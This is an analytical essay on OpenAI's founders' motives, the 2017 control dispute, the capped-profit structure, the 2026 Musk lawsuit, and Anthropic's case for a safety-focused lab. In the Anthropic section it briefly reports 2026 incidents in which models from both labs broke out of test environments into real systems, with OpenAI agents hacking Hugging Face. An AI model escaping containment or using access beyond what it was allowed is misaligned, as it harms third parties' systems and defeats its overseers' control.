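The board was harder to agree on. On 13 September Musk sent Sutskever a plan in which Musk could appoint four directors and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members, or probably 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, and he called 25 per cent influence his "min comfort level".

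How quickly Musk's control changed would have depended on the rule for adding and removing directors. Either step required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, which meant six votes on a board of seven, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. If Musk's four appointees voted together, nobody could remove them and he could keep his majority as long as he liked, so his promise to give up control depended on his still wanting to do so.

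Musk may not have thought of it as a trap. He said that he was "super tired", that the email was approximately right, and that boards of sensible people almost never come down to one vote. If everyone else they had invited was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". Someone planning a dictatorship would not usually write that or aim for a board that could outvote him 12 to 4.

Musk's reasons for wanting control were mixed. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI (2026) recalls him saying that he had suffered before from not having control, that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that his children might one day control AGI. Altman repeated the last point under oath, quoting Musk as saying "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Both accounts are recollections by people Musk was suing, but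 his own email with the 25 per cent minimum is enough to show that he wanted a permanent say.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, and on 19 September they were considering a final commitment. The next day they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had kept quiet about several worries because they were afraid of losing both men as partners.

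They wrote to Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. For example, they recalled him saying that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. If they reported this correctly, he wanted status as well as power, because he could have had the power without the title. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They and Musk all feared that Hassabis might create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

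They were almost as hard on Altman. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" But they credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it.

They then admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed on control because their shares had seemed good enough.

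This admission is about the best evidence of motive in the correspondence, because it was private, embarrassed the people who made it, and gave them no advantage in the negotiation. It also clearly describes their own motivated reasoning. The prospect of money had made the question of who controlled AGI seem less urgent, although neither of them had decided that money mattered more. They noticed this only when they were about to sign.

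Sutskever and Brockman also had something to lose by backing out. They had told Musk that working with him gave them their best chance of success and their "highest" upside, and two people who cared only about returns would presumably have taken the deal. Fear of dictatorship may not have been their only motive, since people who wanted to run OpenAI themselves would also have refused to hand it to Musk. They said they were happy to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable", but nobody accepted the offer. Brockman's private journal, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, further complicates the account of their motives.

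One way to tell whether people fear someone else's control or want control themselves is to ask whether they would accept the same limits on themselves. Musk wanted AI's power spread so that no one company or person had it, and in 2016 he told an aide that this was why they had created OpenAI. A year later he refused to accept less than 25 per cent of the votes on the board. Brockman and Sutskever asked for a rule against control by any single person. The rule would have applied to them too, though they had less to give up because neither was in a position to get such control.

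Musk replied to the email nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that Brockman and Sutskever could either leave or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. His worry was fair, given what they had just told him about their shares. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. According to Zilis, Altman had also lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times", and was taking ten days off to think.

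### Certain failure and the moral high ground

At the end of January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, sent him a chart of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He saw only two ways to avoid this, major expansions of OpenAI and of AI work at Tesla.

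The next day, Musk forwarded Karpathy's advice and called Tesla the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". His conclusion is not very surprising, since he owned a large stake in Tesla, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there.

In one email, Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI, proposing a massive data centre, custom chips and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the beginning of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He also wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he said, OpenAI should make it known that it would not destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It should also try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety, and advise governments impartially.

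Brockman's email shows that by 2018 he thought of the mission as a competitive asset. Musk had also referred to the "moral high ground" the previous September, when he said on a call that in changing to a for-profit they "must tell the story and not lose" it. The pay figures suggest that the mission was useful in recruiting, since OpenAI offered less than Facebook and Google and the mission made up part of the difference. Brockman's word "tool" doesn't prove that the mission was a pose, because people can find a belief useful and still hold it. Both a sincere founder and a cynical one would have wanted to protect that advantage, so we can't tell from the email which Brockman was.

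He also reported that serious people now believed AGI could arrive within ten years, and that they had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This influenced OpenAI's structure more than the moral argument did. The non-profit set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million.

### The capped-profit company

Altman worked on a way to raise money from investors while limiting their returns. In March 2018 Zilis described a version in which a few large companies would invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. When OpenAI announced the new company a year later, the cap for first-round investors was 100 times.

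The company was a partnership controlled by the non-profit. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap each investor negotiated in advance, and anything above it belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. The draft terms included a warning to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

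TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If it returned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it, as in an ordinary company. If it returned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the non-profit $4 billion.

The cap thus matters only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. An investor who thought AGI was a fantasy and hoped for ten times their money gave up nothing by accepting it. It was expensive only for investors who believed OpenAI's forecasts, and they might have accepted it anyway. The cap is also decent evidence that the founders took AGI seriously, because it would be odd to spend a year designing rules for money they never expected to make.

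Birchall called the draft a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause. The limit on profits may also have been less strict than it sounded. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap was to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would reach nearly 250 times after five years. OpenAI's main business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In January 2026, OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake in it at about $130 billion.

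Altman took no shares. He told Musk in August 2018 that he wasn't doing this for the money and liked being "completely unconflicted", though he might want shares if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. Giving up equity in a company he thought could build AGI was a costly choice, and it is evidence against money being his main motive. It doesn't answer the question Brockman and Sutskever had asked him, because he kept a seat on the board and was chief executive by March 2019.

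### How fear of a race added a competitor

Companies were already competing for AI researchers when OpenAI was founded. Facebook was paying Tulloch $800,000 a year before OpenAI tried to hire him, and Google had two AI laboratories. But DeepMind had few rivals openly trying to build AGI, and OpenAI's founders created another because they feared what DeepMind would do if it built AGI first. OpenAI then hired researchers from Google, raised its own salaries, and sought billions of dollars to match Google's computing power.

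OpenAI may even have helped Google at first. Karpathy warned Musk in 2018 that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but published its research "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance immediately and run it on far more machines. That left OpenAI to give up, keep more of its research secret or get much bigger, and it did the last two. By the end of 2022 it was a strong enough competitor for ChatGPT to push Google into merging its laboratories.

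The founders could reply that Google would have built AGI anyway, and that a world with two contestants is safer than a world with one. The strength of that reply depends on how bad Google's control would have been, and they seem to have had little evidence on so important a question. Their evidence included Musk's arguments with Page and a rumour, which Zilis passed on in 2018, that some of Hassabis's colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought he was spying on them. Earlier that year she had told Musk that there was a very low probability of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. During these years Hassabis was trying to get DeepMind out from under Google's control, possibly as something like a non-profit. The released emails contain discussion of outbidding him and slowing him down, but no sign that anybody thought of helping him.

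When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it repeated a promise to merge with a "value-aligned" organisation, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. But the founders had started OpenAI because they thought the leading lab was not value-aligned.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla, where he planned to build his own counterweight to Google. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with both OpenAI and Google.

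## The 2026 trial and what court evidence shows about motive

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He said he had given about $38 million to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business that made them rich. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest early investor, for helping.

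OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk knew this. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI also argued that Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm himself in 2017, on condition that he controlled it. When asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) called him "a frustrated commercial competitor", since by then he owned xAI.

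Both sides spent three weeks arguing about motive, but the court dismissed the claims because Musk had sued too late. A nine-person advisory jury reached that finding on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. According to The Decoder (2026), jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise or had been sincere when they talked about their mission.

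The verdict is still weak evidence about Musk. The American Bazaar reported OpenAI's defence that any harm he complained of had happened before 2021, and the jury accepted that he had waited too long to sue. The delay raises the question of why he sued only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had started a rival. But a person can miss a legal deadline without having known all the facts, so the jury could reach its verdict without concluding that he was lying.

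Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal would be hard to win. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to DW, and the law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals on such a clear rule are very rare. It is unclear how far Musk has pursued the appeal. OpenAI has since written that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but this may only mean that Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

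### Greg Brockman's journal

The most revealing document in the case is a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017 and later had to hand over to Musk's lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers quoted it at length in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sent the case to trial. She dated its most famous line, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", to September 2017, when the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Brockman also wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He thought accepting Musk's terms would wreck "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

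Brockman may have feared an AGI dictatorship, but his worry about the economics makes "Honest Thoughts" weaker evidence of that fear. In that email, sent the same month, he and Sutskever refused to give Musk control of AGI, although they had told Musk that working with him offered the highest upside. Read alone, the email suggests that they chose principle over money. In private, however, Brockman thought that Musk's terms were bad for him financially too. Under one draft from those weeks he would have owned 11.01 per cent of the company, so it would have had to be worth about $9 billion for his shares to be worth $1 billion. Someone who cared only about getting rich might also have refused, if he thought he could do better without Musk.

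By November Musk had stopped funding OpenAI and wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit. On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit public benefit corporation. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a "very nasty fight" over any change, and thought Musk could correctly say that they had not been honest with him. But he also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

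OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts from the November notes. Straight after the line about the lie, Brockman wrote that they could instead truthfully tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He seems to have been looking for a way not to deceive Musk, at least in that passage. The extracts also show that he and Sutskever worried about ending up inside Tesla. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred a for-profit company but preferred the non-profit to Tesla. Sutskever said he could be "made happy in the non-profit world", and Altman said he cared more about keeping the two of them motivated than about the structure.

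Other parts of the extracts give less support to OpenAI's claim that it became a for-profit because its mission needed billions of dollars. In November 2017 Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million over the next year, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He expected this to change after OpenAI's next results in robotics and video games, and the founders told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion. The need for billions was still a forecast when Brockman decided that he wanted a for-profit company. The forecast turned out to be right, but it left more room for motivated reasoning than there would have been if OpenAI had already needed the money.

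OpenAI's post also omits the question about $1 billion and the remark about making the billions, the two lines whose context a reader would most want. The remark might refer to money for computers.

The longer extracts also contain evidence of a wish for status, a motive that neither side had much reason to emphasise. Musk had told the founders that nobody would give them $10 billion, and that he himself was very good at raising money. Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, they would have "shown him that we can outperform him even at something he's great at". The founders usually described fundraising as a regrettable necessity, but here it was also a way to outdo Musk.

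### Brockman's testimony

In his sworn deposition before the trial, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*. His admission that money mattered is credible because he gained nothing by making it and he wrote much the same in his journal. His claim that money was secondary is less reliable because he had a strong reason to make it and nobody else can check it.

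At the trial, Brockman said that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of a company that investors valued at $852 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's non-profit. It was a good question, because Brockman could have given away $29 billion and still had the $1 billion he had asked about in 2017. That he kept the shares is better evidence of what he wants now than of what he wanted in 2017, when he could not have known how much they would be worth. He also admitted that he had never donated the $100,000 he had mentioned in an email asking other people for donations.

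*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's testimony that "steal the non-profit", in the "morally bankrupt" passage, referred to whether to remove Musk from the board. They decided not to. The reporter Elizabeth Lopatto summarised him as saying that removal had felt right for the mission but wrong personally. OpenAI's extracts support this, since they include a note that Sutskever felt "we morally should not be kicking elon out".

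But the explanation covers only half of the passage. Brockman's next words were about converting to a for-profit "without him", and OpenAI created its for-profit company a year after Musk left the board. If Musk left freely and knew what was coming, as OpenAI says, its founders did not do what Brockman had called morally bankrupt. If they misled him, they arguably did. The jury never reached the question of whether they misled him. Brockman had no audience to impress when he wrote the passage, so he probably did have moral doubts about cutting Musk out. It is much harder to say how far those doubts affected what he did.

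### Musk's wish for control and his objections to profit

Musk told the court that he had wanted OpenAI to stay a charity, and his lawyers quoted him as saying on a 2017 call that it should be "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". The notes of that call, which OpenAI published, show that Musk wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", as a b-corp or even a C-corp (an ordinary American company). The non-profit would continue "in some form". He was therefore willing to put a for-profit company at the centre of OpenAI, and OpenAI says he set one up soon after the call.

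Musk also wanted to control whatever replaced the non-profit, as his own emails about board seats show. According to OpenAI, after that negotiation failed, his liaison Shivon Zilis passed on new terms for keeping the non-profit. Musk would get two more board seats, and Brockman and Sutskever would agree not to quit for a time and not to poach OpenAI's staff. By February 2018 Musk was proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla's revenue would pay for the research. Proposing to attach a charity to the listed car company he ran would have been strange if his only objection had been to private profit. OpenAI also says that in early 2017, before these negotiations, he had asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software.

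OpenAI has good reason to publish all this, but some of the same notes reflect rather well on Musk. In November 2017 he complained that he was supplying 70 per cent of OpenAI's cash while other famous backers had given little or nothing. He thought the founders would fail to raise more, but told them to try. He offered to give new donors "any fancy title" and to "diminish my own title" if it helped. Two months earlier, by his co-founders' account, he had said that he needed to be chief executive. He may have cared less about titles once the for-profit company was no longer under consideration.

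Musk's payments also count in his favour. Between leaving the board and September 2020, he gave OpenAI just under $10 million more for its offices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020 he complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This was two years before ChatGPT, and xAI did not exist, so he was not protecting xAI from a competitor, though Tesla was also working on AI.

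That complaint is probably his most convincing evidence of sincerity, but it was awkward for him in court. His fraud claim was in time only if he had discovered the alleged fraud in August 2021 or later. The more clearly he had objected in 2020, the harder it was to argue that he found out in 2023. The lawsuit thus gave Musk a reason to play down how early he had become unhappy with OpenAI, and OpenAI a reason to emphasise it.

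His decision to sue is much weaker evidence of conviction, even though he asked for the damages of more than $130 billion to go to OpenAI's non-profit instead of himself. Removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its corporate structure before it sold shares to the public would have been valuable to xAI even if Musk never received a dollar, so a competitor with no views about charity would have welcomed the same result. The judge allowed evidence about xAI because "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). That evidence included xAI's February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets.

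Musk said much the same things to Altman in private as he did in public. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk, calling him his hero and saying that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He may well have believed this, since he had talked in much the same way in 2015. Once he founded xAI later in 2023, fear for civilisation and his business interests both gave him reason to want OpenAI to slow down.

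Brockman had questioned Musk's sincerity in November 2017. Zilis had told him that Musk would obviously not put his personal fortune into OpenAI, because he was not going to give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why not, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. It's a fair question, but Musk may have honestly thought OpenAI would fail. According to Lopatto, Brockman testified that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed". Whether Musk feared a Google dictatorship or wanted to win, he would not want to waste money on a lab he expected to fail.

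### Altman's testimony and his messages to Microsoft

Altman told the jury that he and his cofounders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. This testimony suited his defense against a plaintiff who had wanted control, but he did not invent the point for the trial. Brockman and Sutskever had already credited him in "Honest Thoughts" with holding firm on it.

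Altman's dealings with Microsoft are less flattering. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for "a new commercial venture" selling hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott's email is useful evidence because he had no part in the founders' quarrel and wrote it six years before the lawsuit. But he was only guessing at what the donors wanted, and Microsoft still invested $1 billion the next year.

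In March 2019 Altman assured Musk that investors in the capped-profit company understood that "they should never expect a profit". An OpenAI representative later testified that the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and that the non-profit would share in further returns only after investors had reached it. Microsoft's $1 billion investment alone gave it rights to as much as $20 billion. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an investor can have a poor chance of an enormous return. But Altman gave Musk, a donor who disliked the idea of private profit, the description that sounded like charity, and the judge saw no evidence that he had told Musk the details of the cap. Altman held no shares, so this doesn't show that he was greedy, but it is a good reason not to treat his emails as a record of what he thought.

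### How far to trust the evidence

The case produced hundreds of pages of private correspondence, which historians often lack. But lawyers chose those pages from a much larger collection, looking for signs of greed and dishonesty in the other side. A message in which Brockman worried sincerely about safety would have been no use to Musk's lawyers. The evidence therefore probably makes the founders look greedier than they were, though we can't tell by how much.

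Extracts also change as people copy them. Roytburg joined Brockman's remark about making the billions to his prediction of a "very nasty fight", as though Brockman had written both under the heading "our plan". In the court's January order, the prediction comes from the 6 November entry and the remark from one written days later. Joined together, they read like a decision to get rich whatever the cost. Gonzalez Rogers's order also needs careful reading, because a judge deciding whether a case should go to trial has to read the evidence in favour of the side that wants one. When she wrote that Musk had insisted throughout on a philanthropic endeavour, or that Brockman's notes could suggest an intention to deceive, she was not stating what she believed had happened.

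Much of the evidence is also missing. In its 2025 request to end the case, OpenAI accuses Musk of offering "no facts, only evasion" under oath, but the supporting passage is blacked out, as is most of OpenAI's account of the 2017 negotiations. The judge also kept two relevant records from the jury. She excluded a law firm's findings about Altman's 2023 dismissal because admitting them would have required a mini-trial about the firm's investigation. She excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left because they were hearsay (statements made outside court) and had no bearing on the point Musk's lawyers wanted to make with them. These rulings were sensible for a trial, but a historian studying motive would want to read both records.

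Brockman's journal is hard to use as evidence of motive because people write down thoughts that they never act on. He told the court that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his work life, and a person doing that might well ask what would make him a billionaire and then forget about it. Written evidence also tends to make the frankest person look the worst. Altman and Musk may have had similar thoughts in 2017 without writing them down, so the journal doesn't show that Brockman was the greediest of the founders.

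The most reliable conclusions are those that don't depend on any one person's good faith. Brockman wanted wealth, as he admitted privately in 2017 and again under oath. Documents from both sides show the four leaders discussing a for-profit company in 2017, so none of them insisted on a pure non-profit. They nearly agreed on how to divide the shares but then fell out over control, which is hard to explain if they wanted only money. Musk's dislike of what OpenAI was becoming is also well established, because he expressed it before he had xAI to protect, even though saying so early damaged his case.

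No document could show what these people would have done if their interests had been different. Musk runs xAI as a for-profit company, so he evidently doesn't object to all for-profit AI, though he can reply that he never asked anyone to donate to xAI. To tell whether he objected to OpenAI's profits or only to other people controlling them, we would need to see how he treated an equally commercial OpenAI that he controlled. For Brockman, the test would have been a for-profit OpenAI that could raise all the capital it needed but gave him no shares, but nobody offered him that, and he may not know himself whether he would have wanted it.

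## Anthropic: building a technology its founders fear

In 2021 Dario Amodei, vice president of research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues to found Anthropic as an alternative. They reasoned that somebody was going to build powerful AI, so it had better be somebody careful. Altman had reasoned similarly in 2015, when he wanted an alternative to Google.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denies that he left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because he disliked selling AI. He had helped build and commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. He says he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", and thought it more productive to run a "clean experiment" that other labs could copy than to argue with someone else's vision. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports a blunter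 reason, that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. He told a Bloomberg interviewer much the same in June 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

Amodei gave these accounts as the head of OpenAI's main rival, which benefits from looking more principled. But Brockman and Sutskever had privately questioned Altman's motives in 2017, so Amodei's distrust is easy to believe. His distrust explains why he left OpenAI, but not why he started another frontier lab rather than criticising OpenAI from somewhere like a university.

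### The case for a safety-minded lab

Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, sums up Anthropic's founding thesis in two parts. Powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier, so they have to be there, and by competing on safety they will pull their rivals upward. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Other developers will soon build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
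2. Researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make AI safe.
3. Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would otherwise lead.
4. Its example makes other developers more careful.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm from making everyone go faster.

Anthropic believed powerful AI was coming soon largely because of scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Anyone with enough money could act on that finding. But Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of its founders had worked out those laws in 2019, and that their team had led the training of GPT-3. Because they had just built the leading model, "someone else will build it" is a weaker excuse for them than for an ordinary engineer. If they had stopped, OpenAI would probably have carried on, but perhaps more slowly.

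Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models because the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and because some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow. Being a customer of another lab would not be enough, because safety researchers need to train models and look inside them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a similar argument for racing, that slowing down gains little if safety research can advance only as fast as AI itself.

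The need for frontier models was less clear in the early years. Anthropic's document describes useful discoveries about how small language models work, which a lab well behind the frontier could have made. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, there was also less to gain from being at the frontier in 2023. His argument is much stronger for 2026, when he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

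Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's incident was worse, with hundreds of AI agents hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) attributes Anthropic's better record partly to luck. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

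Amodei calls the effect on rivals a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals might also have become more careful under pressure from governments or customers, and nobody has measured how much of the change Anthropic caused.

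Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that it also works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, so Anthropic may have been able to get much of the benefit while staying slightly behind.

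### When a careful lab makes things worse

A worked example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe if the new lab never exists. If it does exist, it has a 30 per cent chance of leading the field, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. Otherwise the risk stays at 20 per cent. The total is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

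The new lab has lowered the risk by three percentage points. But if its entry also makes every lab hurry, and this adds more than three points, the world would have been better off without it. In general, the new lab does more harm than good if its entry adds more risk than its chance of leading multiplied by the difference between its rivals' risk and its own. The table gives this limit in percentage points, still assuming that the rivals' risk is 20 per cent.

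| New lab's own risk | 10% chance of leading | 30% chance of leading | 50% chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| **10%** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **15%** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A race to the top would raise the limit on harm from extra speed. If the new lab's example cut the risk from its rivals to 18 per cent, the original total would fall to 15.6 per cent and the limit would rise to 4.4 points. But the new lab may mostly take the lead from the most careful existing lab. If that lab's risk was 12 per cent, the new lab would reduce the total by only 0.6 points.

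The lab's own risk is the least reliable number, because the founders estimate it themselves and nearly everyone who starts a lab thinks they would be careful. If four labs each believe that their own risk is 10 per cent and everyone else's is 20 per cent, all four will enter the race, and at least three will be wrong. Believing that they are more careful than the others could then speed up the race without making anyone safer.

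The same reasoning applies to stopping. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defended Anthropic by supposing that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. But an OpenAI employee could make the same argument with the names swapped and conclude that OpenAI must not stop.

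### How much Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

Even so, Claude seems to have hurried OpenAI. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI had considered launching a chatbot in March 2023, until rumours of Anthropic's project "galvanized Altman" in mid-November 2022. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that staff were given two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, because some executives feared that rivals would upstage them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, which alarmed Google and led it to merge its laboratories.

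These reports rely on unnamed employees, and OpenAI would have released a chatbot soon anyway. Launching an old model four months early also doesn't bring AGI forward by four months. Still, a model that Anthropic had withheld out of caution apparently helped start the most intense period of competition the field had seen.

Later effects are harder to determine. A forum post, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, argues that the 2024 release was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model any sooner, and credits Anthropic with improving OpenAI's safety commitments. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that nearly all insiders agreed Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered by late 2025, and that its programming tool Claude Code "defined the era of coding agents". AI that writes code also speeds up AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI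 had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

Nobody has converted any of this into percentage points of risk, but a rough estimate can start from Amodei's view that an extra year or two, if labs used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose "greatly" means that two years would cut it from 20 to 10 per cent. Each extra month would then lower the risk by about 0.4 points, and hurrying everyone by a little over seven months would cancel the three-point benefit in the example. By Amodei's reasoning, losing a month in 2022 raised the risk by much less than 0.4 points, because there was little to study, while losing a month in 2026 may raise it by more.

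### What a profit-seeking company would have done

In hindsight, holding back Claude looks like Anthropic's most expensive decision, since ChatGPT soon became one of the most popular products in the world. The foreseeable loss was smaller in early 2022. OpenAI had no finished chatbot on sale either, and it later surprised its own staff by rushing one out. Still, a company that cared only about money would probably have tried selling Claude, if only to see whether anyone wanted it.

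Dubach puts more weight on November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and offered Amodei either the job of chief executive or a merger. He declined both, and Dubach argues that no other signal of credibility would have required him to give up more. His refusal counts against the idea that he mainly wanted to run the most famous lab. But he already ran his own lab, with colleagues he trusted, and OpenAI was in chaos, so an ambitious founder might well have refused too.

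All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That is a lot more than most founders promise, and Brockman told the court that he still held nearly $30 billion of his OpenAI shares. But a pledge costs donors nothing until they pay it, as the donations promised to OpenAI in 2015 show. A founder with 1 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion would have $17.5 billion, and could still keep $3.5 billion after honouring the pledge. The founders also still have an incentive to grow the company, because a higher share price gives them more to donate.

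Anthropic's governance should in principle limit that incentive. The company set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and can choose a majority of the company's board. A founder who wanted only money or control would have had little reason to create it. It is unclear whether the trust would work in a crisis. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman but had to take him back within days. On the Lex Fridman podcast, Amodei described Anthropic's arrangements as imperfect people overseeing other imperfect people.

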